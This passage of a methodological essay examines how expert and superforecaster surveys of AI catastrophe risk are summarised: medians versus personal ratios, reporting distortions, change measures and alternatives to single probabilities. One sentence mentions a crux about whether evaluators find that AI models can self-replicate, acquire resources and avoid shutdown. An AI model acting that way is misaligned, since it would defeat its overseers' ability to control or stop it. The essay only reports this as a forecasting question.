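| Maria | 2% | 2% | 1 |
| Tom | 1% | 10% | 10 |
| Nadia | 10% | 20% | 2 |
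| Median | 2% | 10% | 2 |

The medians are 2% and 10%, a five-fold difference. But Maria thinks speed makes no difference to the risk, Tom thinks it multiplies the risk by ten, and Nadia thinks it doubles the risk, so the median of their personal ratios is 2. The 2% in the bottom row is Maria's answer and the 10% is Tom's, so dividing one by the other compares her opinion of one future with his opinion of another.

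A ratio of medians gives some information about individuals. If nobody's rapid answer is more than K times their slow answer, the median rapid answer can't be more than K times the median slow answer. The same holds with "less" in place of "more", so the ratio of medians lies between the lowest and highest personal ratios. If the ratio of medians is 5, at least one person's own ratio is 5 or more and at least one person's is 5 or less.

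We can infer little from the medians about how many panelists think speed affects the risk. Imagine 101 people, of whom 51 answer 2% under slow progress and 50 answer 10%. Under rapid progress, one person moves from 2% to 10% and the other hundred repeat their answers. The median rises from 2% to 10%, a five-fold increase, although only one person thinks speed matters. The panel's real answers are surely less extreme, but clusters of round-number answers can have a similar effect.

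Changing the average changes the result again. In the example of Maria, Tom and Nadia, the mean under rapid progress is 2.5 times the mean under slow progress, while the mean of the three personal ratios is 4.3. With geometric means, both calculations give 2.7, whether we divide one geometric mean by the other or take the geometric mean of the ratios 1, 10 and 2, because the ratio of two products equals the product of the ratios. However, the geometric mean is no use if anyone answers 0%. The median of personal ratios can often still be used, since somebody who moves from 0% to 1% can count as having a ratio above everyone else's. Only a person who answers 0% both times has no ratio.

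Measurement theory can't detect this problem, as another of the wave's findings shows. The median forecast for cybercrime losses reported to the FBI in 2031 is $46 billion under slow progress and $70 billion under rapid progress, and the institute reports that losses would be "roughly 52% higher". Money is measured on a ratio scale, so the 52% would be the same in euros, but it is a ratio of medians, and the typical panellist might expect a rise of 20% or of 90%. Likewise, "The medians differ five-fold" is meaningful on a shared probability scale, and true, but it is a different claim from "Experts think that rapid progress would multiply the risk by five", which is also meaningful but for which the two medians are poor evidence.

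*Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* describes a similar finding in a way that invites the same confusion. The study asked 46 specialists in biology and biosecurity for the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills 100,000 people. The median expert's baseline was 0.3%, and "this estimate then rose to 1.5%" assuming that language models had gained several new abilities. If both figures are medians, they may well come from two different experts, although the wording suggests that one expert raised their estimate fivefold.

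### AI's share of the danger

The ninth wave also asked for the probability of a catastrophe from any cause. This time, the Forecasting Research Institute divided each respondent's probability of an AI catastrophe by their probability of any catastrophe before taking the median. The median expert attributed 67% of the risk this century to AI under rapid progress and roughly 30% under slow progress.

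These are medians of personal ratios, so they describe opinions that people's own answers imply. For rapid progress, the median probability was 10% for an AI catastrophe by 2100 and 15% for any catastrophe, so dividing the medians happens to give two-thirds as well. The agreement is reassuring, but the example of Maria, Tom and Nadia shows that the two calculations can give different results.

The shares of different causes can add up to more than 100%, because one century can contain two catastrophes. For a coherent person, the ratio is the probability that AI causes a catastrophe given that at least one catastrophe happens. Suppose somebody gives AI a 10% chance of causing one, gives all other causes together a 10% chance, and treats the two as independent. The chance of at least one catastrophe is then 19%, so AI's share is 53%, and so is the share of the other causes. Someone who answered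 10% for AI and 15% for any cause could put pandemics, nuclear war and all other non-AI causes together anywhere between 5% and 15%, so AI's two-thirds share doesn't limit the other causes to one-third.

Panellists also disagreed about which catastrophes to attribute to AI. Those who attributed a high share to AI argued that it is becoming involved in every route to disaster, while those who attributed a low share considered the other dangers substantial in their own right. Two people with the same expectations about engineered pathogens could report different shares if only one of them blames AI for a pathogen it helped to design.

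### Which distortions leave a personal ratio alone

A personal ratio has a further advantage, which is that it survives one kind of private distortion. Suppose each person i exaggerates every probability by their own constant factor kᵢ, so that a credence of c becomes a report of kᵢc. Writing c_R and c_S for the person's credences under rapid and slow progress, the ratio of their reports is

kᵢc_R / kᵢc_S = c_R / c_S.

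Each expert's factor cancels in that expert's ratio, so every personal ratio is correct, and so is the median of those ratios, even though the factors are unknown. The same is true of AI's share of the risk.

The ratio of medians, however, is sure to stay the same only if everyone multiplies their credences by the same factor. Suppose the three pairs of numbers in the example are credences, and Maria multiplies hers by five when she reports them, while Tom and Nadia report theirs exactly. Maria now writes 10% and 10%. The median under slow progress rises to 10% and the median under rapid progress stays at 10%, so the five-fold gap disappears. The personal ratios are still 1, 10 and 2.

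Multiplying every credence by the same constant is the only distortion that preserves all of a person's ratios. If a distortion f satisfies f(x)/f(y) = x/y for every pair of credences x and y, then f(x)/x = f(y)/y, so f(x)/x is the same constant for every credence.

A power function changes these ratios. If a person reports cᵃ instead of their credence c, a ratio of q between two credences becomes qᵃ between the reports. Someone who reports square roots and whose answers differ five-fold has credences that differ 25-fold, while someone who reports squares has credences that differ by a factor of 2.2. For AI's share, a reported two-thirds would mean 44% in the first case and 82% in the second. If everyone uses the same power, the same person still has the median ratio, but if people use different powers, that person may change. For example, if Maria's true ratio is 4 and she reports square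 roots, while Tom's is 3 and he reports squares, their reported ratios are 2 and 9, which reverses their order.

The assumption that people exaggerate by a constant factor makes sense only for small probabilities, since someone who tripled every probability would report a credence of 50% as 150%. Multiplying the odds by a constant factor works across the whole scale. Someone with credences of 2% and 10% who triples their odds reports 5.8% and 25%. The ratio of probabilities falls from 5 to 4.3, but the odds ratio stays at 5.4. An analyst who suspects this kind of exaggeration should therefore compute each respondent's odds ratio.

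Whether people distort in either way is an empirical question. A respondent who never writes anything between 0% and 1% would break both rules, because they would report credences of 0.01% and 1% both as 1%, erasing a hundred-fold difference. That habit would matter a great deal for the 2030 question, where half the experts answered 0.08% or less under slow progress. The safest statistic is a count of the experts who gave a higher probability under rapid progress than under slow progress. It is meaningful even under private distortion, and it would show how many experts think speed adds to the danger.

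### When 23% wasn't a probability

All of these distortions start from a credence in the event the reader cares about. One figure from the panel's first wave was not such a credence, although the report presented it as one. In the version released on 10 November 2025, Murphy and colleagues wrote that "the average expert thinks there is a 23% chance" that the world in 2030 will most resemble the rapid scenario, and a 28% chance of progress levelling off near the slow one. They contrasted this with AI company leaders' predictions of human-level or superhuman AI between 2026 and 2029.

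Respondents estimated "what percent of LEAP panelists will choose" each scenario (slow, moderate or rapid) as the best match at the end of 2030. An answer of 23% is therefore a forecast of a vote share, not the probability of that scenario. A politician who expects 45% of the vote, for example, may be nearly certain of losing.

The two quantities are related, but only loosely. Let p be a respondent's probability that progress really will be rapid. Let a be the share of the panel that they expect to choose "rapid" if it is, and b the share that they expect to choose it if it isn't. The share they should expect overall is

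s = pa + (1 − p)b.

Very different opinions can produce the same answer:

| Probability of rapid progress (p) | Share choosing "rapid" if progress is rapid (a) | Share choosing "rapid" if it isn't (b) | Expected share (s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | Any | 23% | 23% |
| 10% | 95% | 15% | 23% |
| 23% | 100% | 0% | 23% |
| 40% | 50% | 5% | 23% |

Only in the third row, where the respondent trusts the panel to be unanimous and right, does the answer equal the probability.

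This is why no rescaling can repair the figure. A rescaling converts each number to only one other number, but a vote share of 23% is compatible with probabilities of 0%, 10%, 23% and 40%. The order of the answers is unreliable too. Someone with p at 10%, a at 100% and b at 20% should answer 28%, while someone with p at 25%, a at 80% and b at 0% should answer 20%, so the person who thinks rapid progress less likely gives the higher number. Even under private distortion, the weakest of the three assumptions, a person's report rises with their credence in the event. Here a report can rise because the respondent expects the panel to be more easily impressed.

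The expected share is the probability that a panellist picked at random in 2030 will choose "rapid", so it is a prediction about a future survey. Respondents also might not have reported the expected share. Suppose a person gives rapid progress a 20% chance and expects 90% of the panel to choose it if it happens and 10% if it doesn't. The expected share is 26%, but the most likely share is 10%. The person would get the best expected score by answering 26% under a rule that penalises squared errors, but 10% under one that penalises absolute errors.

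The organisers asked in this way so that they could score the forecasts. No official statistic will record whether progress was "rapid", so they planned to ask the panel, or a similar one, in December 2030 which scenario best matched events, and to compare the forecasts with that vote. The drawback is that this is no longer the question most readers want answered.

Readers noticed the mismatch soon after publication, and the institute changed its report and public summary. The corrected sentence says that the average expert thinks 23% of panellists will choose the rapid scenario. This matches the question the experts were asked, but some may have answered a different one. The scenarios filled several pages, and at least one superforecaster later said he had given his own probability by mistake. If some experts did the same, the 23% averages two different quantities in unknown proportions.

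Even a direct question about probability would have needed careful reporting, because respondents had to choose which of three scenarios matched best. Anyone who expected less progress than the slow scenario described had to count that as "slow", and a future could be closest to "rapid" even if no AI had written a prize-worthy novel.

In the same report, 23% of experts expected AI to saturate FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by 2030. This 23% is easily confused with the previous one, but it is a share of experts, namely those whose median forecast was a score of at least 90%. More exactly, it is the average of the share at or above 90% and the share strictly above 90%.

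The mistake matters for the ninth wave because combining its conditional forecasts requires a probability for each scenario. The first wave's figures of 28% for slow progress, 23% for rapid and the remaining 49% for moderate are forecasts of votes rather than probabilities of the scenarios. Using them as weights would give a sensible-looking but worthless estimate of the risk under moderate progress. The slow and rapid medians of 2% and 10% would contribute 2.9 points to the risk by 2100, so the risk under moderate progress would have to be about 4.4% to reach the experts' overall median of 5%.

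By the eighth wave, in April and May 2026, the panel used a better form of question. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that the survey asked for the probability that, before 2100, more than half the panellists will agree that artificial general intelligence exists. The definition required AI to outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost. The median expert's answer was 80%.

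That answer is a probability, and asking about a majority makes it much less sensitive to mistaken votes. Suppose someone gives such AI an 80% chance of arriving, and expects 70% of the panel to recognise it if it does and 10% to announce it wrongly if it doesn't. The share of the panel they expect to say it has arrived is 58%, but their probability that a majority will say so is 80%, the same as their probability that it arrives. These two probabilities differ only if they think that most of the panel could be wrong.

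The institute's heading for this result adds "a median forecast that it will occur by 2050". The median date of 2050 applies only if a majority agrees before 2100. Someone who gave both median answers would therefore put the chance of agreement by 2050 at half of 80%, or 40%.

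## How much did opinion move? Three measurements of change

When organisers ask people the same question twice, they usually report how far the answers moved. That distance depends on the scale, as does the gap between two groups. A study in which two camps try to persuade each other has to measure both.

### Eight weeks of argument

The 2022 tournament had brought experts and superforecasters hardly any closer on AI, and some readers blamed shallow engagement. In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a project with fewer participants and asked for more of their time. The institute recruited 11 sceptics and 11 people who were concerned about AI (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*). The sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, had all put the probability of extinction by AI below 1% in the tournament. The concerned participants were AI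 safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject, and the institute expected their answers to be above 10%.

For eight weeks, the sceptics and the concerned participants argued on an online forum and in fortnightly one-to-one calls, where each person had to summarise the other's view. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31. Everyone forecast whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. By the end, each side could state the other's best arguments fairly well, but they still disagreed.

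| | Start | End | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median sceptic | 0.10% | 0.12% | |
| Median concerned participant | 25% | 20% | |
| Gap in percentage points | 24.9 | 19.9 | 20% |
| Gap in log-odds | 5.81 | 5.34 | 8% |

In points, the sceptics contributed almost nothing to the convergence, because their median rose by only 0.02. In log-odds they contributed 39% of it.

Even the direction of the sceptics' change depends on which summary statistic is used. Their median rose, but their arithmetic mean fell from 0.54% to 0.46%. The geometric mean of their odds, which Rosenberg and colleagues don't report but which can be calculated from the individual forecasts they list, rose from 0.023% to 0.060%. The arithmetic mean fell because one person went from 3% to 2%, and it would have risen without that person. Two people with forecasts near zero account for the rise in the geometric mean,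 which would otherwise have fallen. One corrected a typing error, and the other raised a forecast a hundredfold over the course of the project, conceding that the last revision had "very little in the way of logic" behind it.

Counting how many people moved in each direction avoids the need to choose an average. Five sceptics raised their forecasts, four lowered them, one kept the same number and one corrected the typing error, so the sceptics showed no clear movement either way. Among the concerned participants, six lowered their forecasts, five kept them and nobody raised one. The statement "more of the concerned participants became less worried than became more worried" is therefore meaningful even under private distortion, provided that each person used numbers the same way both times.

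That proviso can fail. One sceptic lowered a forecast from 0.2% to 0.1% and explained that the earlier figure had been "hedging up", partly out of a dislike of forecasting 0%. This person's reporting habit may have changed more than their credence. Another sceptic raised a forecast after rereading the definition and noticing that a collapse before 2100 would count even if the last humans died later, so their two forecasts were partly about different events.

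The numbers also don't show whether participants persuaded each other. Three of the six concerned participants whose opinions moved credited the reaction of politicians and the public to recent AI progress, not anything the sceptics had told them.

### A question worth one point in twenty

The participants also looked for cruxes, questions that would be answered by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds about 2100. They and the organisers proposed about 250 candidates. The most useful one for bringing the sides together was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, or a similar project would find that leading models can plan their own replication, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Rosenberg and colleagues estimate that learning the answer would close about 5% of the disagreement, or roughly 1 point of a 20-point gap.

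Suppose a sceptic puts the risk at 0.1% and a concerned person puts it at 20%. A 1-percentage-point move towards the other side shrinks both the ratio between their estimates and the gap in log-odds far more if the sceptic makes it.

| Move | Gap closed in points | Gap closed in log-odds | Change in the person's odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptic rises from 0.1% to 1.1% | 5% | 44% | Multiplied by 11.1 |
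| Concerned person falls from 20% to 19% | 5% | 1% | Divided by 1.07 |

The first move would also be far more surprising to the person making it. A coherent person's current probability is the average of the probabilities they might hold later, weighted by how likely each is. Someone at 0.1% can therefore see at most a 9% chance of moving to 1.1% or higher after learning the answer to some question, because a larger chance would put the average above 0.1%. Someone at 20% could be almost 99% sure of slipping to 19%, if the remaining chance was of a jump to 100%.

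The organisers ranked all 121 pairs of opponents by how much this crux would reduce their disagreement. The published 5% is for the median pair, Blake, a sceptic, and Yael, a concerned participant (both aliases). It is not based on points alone or log-odds alone.

| | Now | If testers find the abilities | If they don't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blake's probability of catastrophe | 0.20% | 0.22% | 0.196% |
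| Yael's probability of catastrophe | 22.9% | 30.5% | 19.4% |
| Gap in points | 22.7 | 30.3 | 19.2 |

Rosenberg and colleagues measured disagreement with the log score, which is the logarithm of the probability a forecaster gave to what actually happened. They added what each person would gain on average by adopting the other's forecast, if the other were right. For probabilities a and b, the sum is

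a ln(a/b) + (1 − a) ln((1 − a)/(1 − b)) + b ln(b/a) + (1 − b) ln((1 − b)/(1 − a)).

Collecting the terms in a and b turns this into

(a − b) × (log-odds of a − log-odds of b).

Their measure is the gap in percentage points multiplied by the gap in log-odds. Blake gave the finding a 15% chance and Yael 31.5%, which the organisers pooled by the geometric mean of odds to get 22.2%. With 22.2% as the weight, the product falls by 5.3% on average, the gap in points by 4.6%, and the gap in log-odds by only 1.7%. The organisers give the expected gap as 21.48 points, which is the original 22.7 reduced by the percentage fall in the product. Averaging the two later gaps in points directly gives 21.7. Both methods show a fall of about 1 point, so the headline figure in points is sound.

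That point disappears only because the two people disagree about how likely the finding is. If we use Yael's own 31.5% for that chance, the weighted average of 30.5% and 19.4% is 22.9%, which is where Yael started, and the expected gap in points doesn't shrink. The pooled chance is lower than Yael's, so it gives more weight to the case in which Yael becomes less worried.

The same arithmetic explains why one crux would push people furthest apart. That crux was whether at least three of five named alignment researchers would say by 2030 that they had halved their own estimates of the risk. A concerned participant with the alias Riley gave this a 20% chance and thought it would be good news. Riley's opponent in the median pair gave it 1%. Pooling their probabilities lowers Riley's chance of good news, so Riley's average forecast of the risk rises and the gap widens.

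### Evidence and expected deaths

The case for log-odds rests on Bayes's rule. Evidence multiplies a person's odds by some factor L, so it adds a fixed amount to their log-odds:

new log-odds = old log-odds + ln L.

The starting point cancels, so the distance a person moves in log-odds measures how strong they took the evidence to be. Evidence with an L of 11.1 would move a sceptic from 0.1% to 1.1% and a concerned person from 20% to 74%. The gap between them would grow from 19.9 percentage points to 72, even though they agreed on how strong the evidence was, while the gap in log-odds would stay at 5.52. If two coherent people move closer in log-odds after learning the same thing, they must have disagreed about its strength, but they can move closer in percentage points without any such disagreement, just because both became less worried.

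Rosenberg and colleagues gave a similar reason for using logarithms, namely that a change from 0.1% to 0.2% often matters more than one from 15% to 18%. In log-odds, the first change is about three times as large. But the log-score measure they use for how much a person learns gives the second change nearly nine times as much weight, because it also depends on the size of the change in percentage points.

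Log-odds have a serious weakness near zero, where people are least sure what their numbers mean. The sceptic who raised a forecast a hundredfold, and who said the difficulty was deciding how many zeros to write after the decimal point, moved by 4.6 in log-odds. A concerned participant who went from 60% to 30%, after seeing the public and leading figures start to take the danger seriously, moved by 1.25. It's hard to believe that the sceptic had received more than three times as much evidence.

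Percentage points remain the right unit for expected harm, since a one-point drop in extinction risk prevents 80 million expected deaths, whether the risk falls from 20% to 19% or from 1.1% to 0.1%. A government choosing between two safety measures of equal cost should prefer the one that removes more points. Choosing by log-odds would be a mistake, because cutting a risk from one in a million to one in a billion is an enormous change on that scale but saves only about 8,000 expected lives.

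Some decisions can be made without knowing either distance. One sceptic thought governments should respond the same way to a 1% chance that 60% of humanity would die as to a 25% chance, because both are far too high. On this view, it matters more that both chances exceed the threshold for government action than that they differ by 24 percentage points.

The organisers also asked about that smaller disaster. The median concerned participant gave a 32% chance that AI would kill more than 60% of humanity within a five-year period before 2100, and the median sceptic gave 1%. Rosenberg and colleagues describe these forecasts as closer together than those for existential catastrophe at the end of the project. They are closer as a ratio (32 against 167) and in log-odds (3.8 against 5.3), but further apart in percentage points (31 against 19.9). If we assume shared distortion, there is no fact about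 which disagreement is larger.

### Fewer high answers, the same median

In the Expert Survey on Progress in AI, the mean probability of extremely bad long-run outcomes fell from 14% in 2022 to 9% in 2023, a drop of more than a third, while the median stayed at 5%. Whether the survey shows a change therefore depends on whether readers use the mean or the median.

The share of respondents who gave such outcomes at least a 10% chance fell from 48% to 38%. For that alone to lower the mean by 5 points, ten respondents in every hundred would have had to lower their answers by 50 points each. So either the people who left the upper group had been very worried, or those who remained lowered their answers too.

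A smaller share of respondents gave at least 10% in 2023. Of the statements about change, this one needs the fewest assumptions. It is meaningful under shared distortion, provided that the same distortion applied in both years. A fall that large would occur by chance less than once in ten thousand times. "The median stayed the same" is meaningful under the same condition, but it is uninformative because so many respondents answered 5%.

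The claim that the mean fell needs more support. It would hold on every scale if the 2023 answers were no higher at any percentile, which an analyst could check using the individual answers. The rule that the five outcomes must total 100% also preserves the order of the two means, unless respondents distort their numbers and then adjust them to reach that total.

Grace and colleagues report that the mean for extremely good outcomes also fell, so the lower mean for extremely bad outcomes is not simply a turn towards optimism. *AI Impacts 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* lists the 2023 means, from extremely good to extremely bad, as 23%, 29%, 21%, 18% and 9%. Because the five means must add up to 100%, the falls at both ends mean that researchers, on average, moved probability towards the middle.

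The questions that asked directly about extinction or similarly severe disempowerment show no comparable fall.

| Question | Mean in 2022 | Mean in 2023 | Median in both years |
|---|---|---|---|
| General version | 15.7% (149 answers) | 16.2% (1,321 answers) | 5% |
| Control version | 20.5% (162 answers) | 19.4% (661 answers) | 10% |

One mean rose and the other fell, both by less than the roughly 2 points that chance would typically produce with so few answers in 2022. A 5-point fall would probably have been visible on the general version, but the data can't rule out a fall that large on the control version. The claim that researchers became less worried about extinction by AI therefore has little support, even if we accept comparing means.

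The long-run question had 559 answers in 2022, from researchers who had published at two venues, and 2,704 in 2023, from researchers who had published at six. Grace and colleagues found no sign that the extra venues had much effect on opinion, but comparing the two groups can't show how many individuals, if any, raised or lowered their estimates.

### Before and after a talk at Harvard

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* did survey the same people twice. On 11 March 2026, Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued at Harvard for about 13 minutes that advanced AI threatens human extinction. Greg Kestin of Harvard's physics department then questioned him and raised objections for 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions for another 13. Kestin and Soares also wrote the paper. About 180 people attended, and 89 of them answered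 the anonymous survey both before and after the event.

Both surveys told people to assume that AI companies would proceed largely unimpeded, and each person chose one of seven bands for the probability of extinction or similar disempowerment. Afterwards 29 people chose a higher band than before, six chose a lower one and 54 chose the same one.

To calculate means, Kestin and Soares replaced each band with its midpoint, so "40–60%" became 50%. The mean of these midpoints rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. The median answer moved from the 40–60% band to the 60–80% band, which they report as a rise from 50% to 70%, although no respondent gave either number. With 89 people, the median is the 45th answer in order, so a net movement of one person across the 60% line, perhaps from 59% to 61%, could have shifted the median by a whole band.

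The recorded answers also don't prove that the mean rose. If each of the 54 people who stayed in the same band had lowered their estimate by about 11 points, the true mean wouldn't have risen. Five of the seven bands are wide enough to contain such a change. A shift like this is implausible, but the recorded answers don't rule it out.

Midpoints also settle how large each step between bands is, and another scale would give a different order.

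| Step up | In points | In log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| Under 5% to 5–20% | 10 | 1.72 |
| 5–20% to 20–40% | 17.5 | 1.10 |
| 20–40% to 40–60% | 20 | 0.85 |
| 40–60% to 60–80% | 20 | 0.85 |
| 60–80% to 80–95% | 17.5 | 1.10 |
| 80–95% to above 95% | 10 | 1.72 |

The steps that are largest in percentage points are smallest in log-odds. This also affects one of the study's significance tests, because the Wilcoxon signed-rank test ranks people's changes by size before comparing increases with decreases.

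The count of 29 against six needs no midpoints. A higher band means a higher answer whatever the bands are worth, so the count is meaningful under private distortion if each person used the bands consistently. Kestin and Soares also report a likelihood ratio of 3,734 to 1, which uses only this count. It compares the probability of 29 upward moves out of 35 if each has a 29/35 chance of being upward with the probability if upward and downward moves are equally likely:

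(29/35)²⁹ × (6/35)⁶ ÷ (1/2)³⁵ ≈ 3,734.

The figure somewhat overstates the support for the first hypothesis, because the authors chose 29/35 to fit the result. But if upward and downward moves were equally likely, 29 or more of the 35 moves would be upward only about six times in 100,000.

A count loses information about the size of the changes, as the breakdown by prior familiarity with the arguments shows. This breakdown leaves out the one person who had heard nothing about the arguments.

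| Prior familiarity | People | Moved up | Moved down | Change in coded mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 9 | 0 | +12 points |
| Moderate | 31 | 12 | 3 | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 7 | 1 | +3 points |
| Expert | 10 | 0 | 2 | −4 points |

The mean of the coded answers moved almost as far for people with moderate familiarity as for those with a little. However, upward movers outnumbered downward movers by 60% of the less familiar group and by only 29% of the moderately familiar group. Some people with moderate familiarity must have jumped several bands, which the count treats the same as a jump of one. By both measures, newcomers moved up more than experts did, although two experts moving down is weak evidence.

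It is harder to tell whether the talk changed what people believed or what they were willing to write down. Kestin and Soares acknowledge that attendees may have felt pressure to give higher answers after hearing the case for danger, and that anonymity only partly removes this pressure. Everyone who answered both surveys attended the talk, so there is no comparison group. Another 40 people answered only the first survey. If all of them had become less worried, downward moves would outnumber upward ones by 46 to 29.

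## Proposals to stop asking for a single probability

Nearly everybody who is asked for a single percentage on a form gives one, including people who have no settled opinion. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, want governments to disregard such numbers. Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, a brief for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, wants experts to answer two more questions alongside the usual one.

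### What could back up a number

Narayanan and Kapoor start from the premise that a government should give its citizens reasons for its policies. If it restricts the open release of AI models because someone put the risk of extinction at 10%, it should be able to justify that estimate. They see three ways a forecaster could persuade a sceptic to accept such an estimate.

One way to estimate a probability is by induction from similar cases. For example, an insurer predicts a driver's accidents from the records of comparable drivers. For extinction by AI, people have tried using animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and deadly accidents as comparisons, but none of these helps predict whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

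A precise probability can also be deduced from a trusted model. Sherlock Holmes can put the chance of catching a thief at exactly two-thirds because he has worked out that the thief is searching six busts for a hidden jewel. Asteroids are a rare real example among threats to humanity. Astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate to large ones, and data from nuclear tests help show how much dust would ruin agriculture. No comparable model exists for technological progress and government.

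Judgement is the remaining basis for a probability, and Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a forecaster's good record does little to support it. They say that a record on elections is little evidence of skill at forecasting AI, and that exaggerating small risks barely changes a forecaster's score. They imagine one forecaster who always gives the true probability and another who does the same but never goes below 1%. With the logarithmic score, it would take about a hundred million forecasts to be 95% sure that the first forecaster would have the better score.

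That figure holds only if the two people forecast different events. If they answer the same questions, their scores differ only where the true probability is below 1%, and their luck on everything else cancels out. About 100,000 questions would then be enough to detect a habit of exaggerating small risks, or about 1,000 if every question concerned such a rare event. The problem about elections is harder, because someone who doesn't exaggerate the risk of dying from lightning may still exaggerate the risk from AI.

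Narayanan and Kapoor's objection does not make the survey results meaningless in the technical sense. They suspect that the forecasts are too high, and a forecast can be too high only if it has a definite meaning. They also accept that giving a unique event a probability is legitimate in principle. They object to the grounds for the number, but a person can have a credence without good grounds for it. For example, someone may be 70% confident that a horse will win because they like its name. A survey that records 70% has measured that person's confidence correctly, even though the figure gives nobody a good reason to bet on the horse.

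Grace, in the AI Impacts FAQ, defends using the answers in policy too. She argues that rushing a technology and regulating it are both bets on guesses about the future, and that where no trustworthy model exists, the guesses of many fairly well-informed people are often better than the unstated guesses of whoever has to decide. She doesn't think the forecasts are very reliable, and would often prefer that people use them as a reason for closer study than act on the exact figures. Hickman (2024), in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment*, adds that numerical forecasts let others check who has been right about AI progress. That helps with milestones, which Narayanan and Kapoor also think worth forecasting, but not with extinction, because no one would be alive to check the forecast if it came true.

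Grace argues persuasively that ignoring the numbers isn't neutral, but the argument doesn't show that each respondent had a single number to give.

### Belief, plausibility and ignorance

Lohn objects that a single probability mixes randomness with ignorance. He imagines someone who has seen three faces of a six-sided die, one with a star and two blank. One of the six faces certainly has a star, so the evidence supports rolling a star to degree 1/6, which he calls Belief. Two faces certainly have none, so the evidence leaves open a star to degree 4/6, which he calls Plausibility. If asked for a single probability, the person might say 1/3, because one of the three faces they have seen has a star.

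Lohn writes such an opinion as a confidence triplet [C, N, I], where C is certainty that the event will happen, N is certainty that it won't, and I is ignorance. The three numbers add up to 1, and

Belief = C, Plausibility = C + I, probability = C/(C + N).

The die's triplet is [1/6, 2/6, 3/6]. To get triplets from experts, Lohn would ask how strong the evidence is for a catastrophe and how strong it is against one. An expert who answers 10% and 30% has the triplet [0.1, 0.3, 0.6], which gives a Belief of 10%, a Plausibility of 70% and a probability of 25%.

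Very different triplets can give the same probability. An expert with [0.25, 0.75, 0] and one with [0.001, 0.003, 0.996] would both report 25%, but the second has almost no evidence either way. Lohn also shows that sceptics at 0.1% and concerned participants at 25%, a 250-fold gap, could see equally strong evidence for catastrophe. If the sceptics hold [0.0005, 0.4995, 0.5] and the concerned participants hold [0.0005, 0.0015, 0.998], they differ only in how much evidence they see against catastrophe and how much they don't know.

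These examples depend on the formula C/(C + N), which divides the ignorance in the same proportions as the evidence. Splitting it evenly instead would give 5/12 for the die, and 25% and 49.9% for the two experts. The triplets give no reason to prefer either method.

An analyst who only partly trusts an expert can discount the expert's triplet. If the expert gives [0.2, 0.8, 0] and the analyst considers them 30% reliable, the analyst multiplies the first two numbers by 0.3 and assigns the rest to ignorance, giving [0.06, 0.24, 0.7]. Plausibility rises from 20% to 76%. The probability is still 20%, so a reader who saw only that number wouldn't know the analyst had doubts.

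Lohn offers three ways to combine experts. Suppose one has the triplet [0.15, 0.85, 0] and the other [0.2, 0.8, 0].

- They agree on catastrophe to degree 0.15 × 0.2 = 0.03, and on no catastrophe to degree 0.85 × 0.8 = 0.68. The remaining 0.29 is conflict.
- **Yager's rule** counts the conflict as ignorance, giving [0.03, 0.68, 0.29].
- **Dempster's rule** discards the conflict and divides the rest by 0.71, giving [0.042, 0.958, 0].
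- **Logarithmic pooling** takes the geometric mean of each entry and rescales the results to add up to 1, giving [0.174, 0.826, 0].

Yager's and Dempster's rules are for experts with independent evidence, and logarithmic pooling is for experts who interpret the same evidence differently. When experts assign no weight to ignorance, logarithmic pooling is the same as the geometric pooling of odds that Bates used.

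Suppose ten researchers in a survey each write 5%. If an analyst treats the other 95% as certainty that there will be no catastrophe, Dempster's rule gives a combined probability of about 1 in 6 trillion, while logarithmic pooling gives 5%. If the analyst treats the 95% as ignorance, Dempster's rule gives a Belief of 40%. Pooling is the more sensible method because researchers read many of the same papers, but the analyst can't tell from a bare 5% how to fill in the triplet. Lohn admits that the rules can give strange and varied results and that none is always best.

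Answers to Lohn's two questions need a shared standard, as probabilities do, and Lohn's courtroom example suggests one. If a witness who is 80% reliable accuses Colonel Mustard, the testimony supports his guilt to degree 0.8 and his innocence to degree 0, because testimony from an unreliable witness isn't evidence either way. A Belief of 6% in an AI catastrophe would then mean evidence as strong as the testimony of a witness who is 6% reliable. Few people have practised judging evidence that way. Unless respondents share a standard like this, their answers can be distorted just as reported probabilities can.

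### When neither event ranks above the other

Suppose Omar, an AI researcher, is asked whether extinction by AI before 2100 is more or less likely than drawing the one marked ball from fifty. Even after careful thought, he can't rank either above the other, and he doesn't consider them equally likely. His comparisons break the completeness axiom, de Finetti's requirement that a person can compare any two events. No single probability can represent his comparisons, because it would have to be above, below or equal to 2%, and each option would imply a comparison he doesn't make.

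The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) describes a way to tell indecision from indifference, which can look the same. A small improvement to one side breaks a tie but needn't end indecision. A researcher could offer Omar an urn with 20 marked balls in 1,000, then mark one more. He would now judge drawing a marked ball the more likely event if he had been indifferent, but would probably still be undecided if he had been undecided before.

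The researcher can find where Omar's indecision begins and ends by changing the number of marked balls. Suppose he is more confident in extinction than in any draw with a chance below 0.1%, less confident in it than in any draw with a chance above 10%, and undecided in between. Theorists represent such a person with an imprecise credence, which is a set of probability functions, one for each way of completing his ranking that keeps the comparisons he does make. The probabilities these functions give to extinction range from 0.1% to 10%.

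Patrick Suppes, whose 1963 survey with Zinnes set out the standard theory, later criticised the axioms that yield exact probabilities and proposed alternatives for upper and lower probabilities in *The Measurement of Belief* (1974). In *Approximate Probability and Expectation of Gambles* (1975), he called the desire for unique values "a remnant of past hopes for an orderly, thoroughly deterministic universe."

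### Testing statements on a range from 0.1% to 10%

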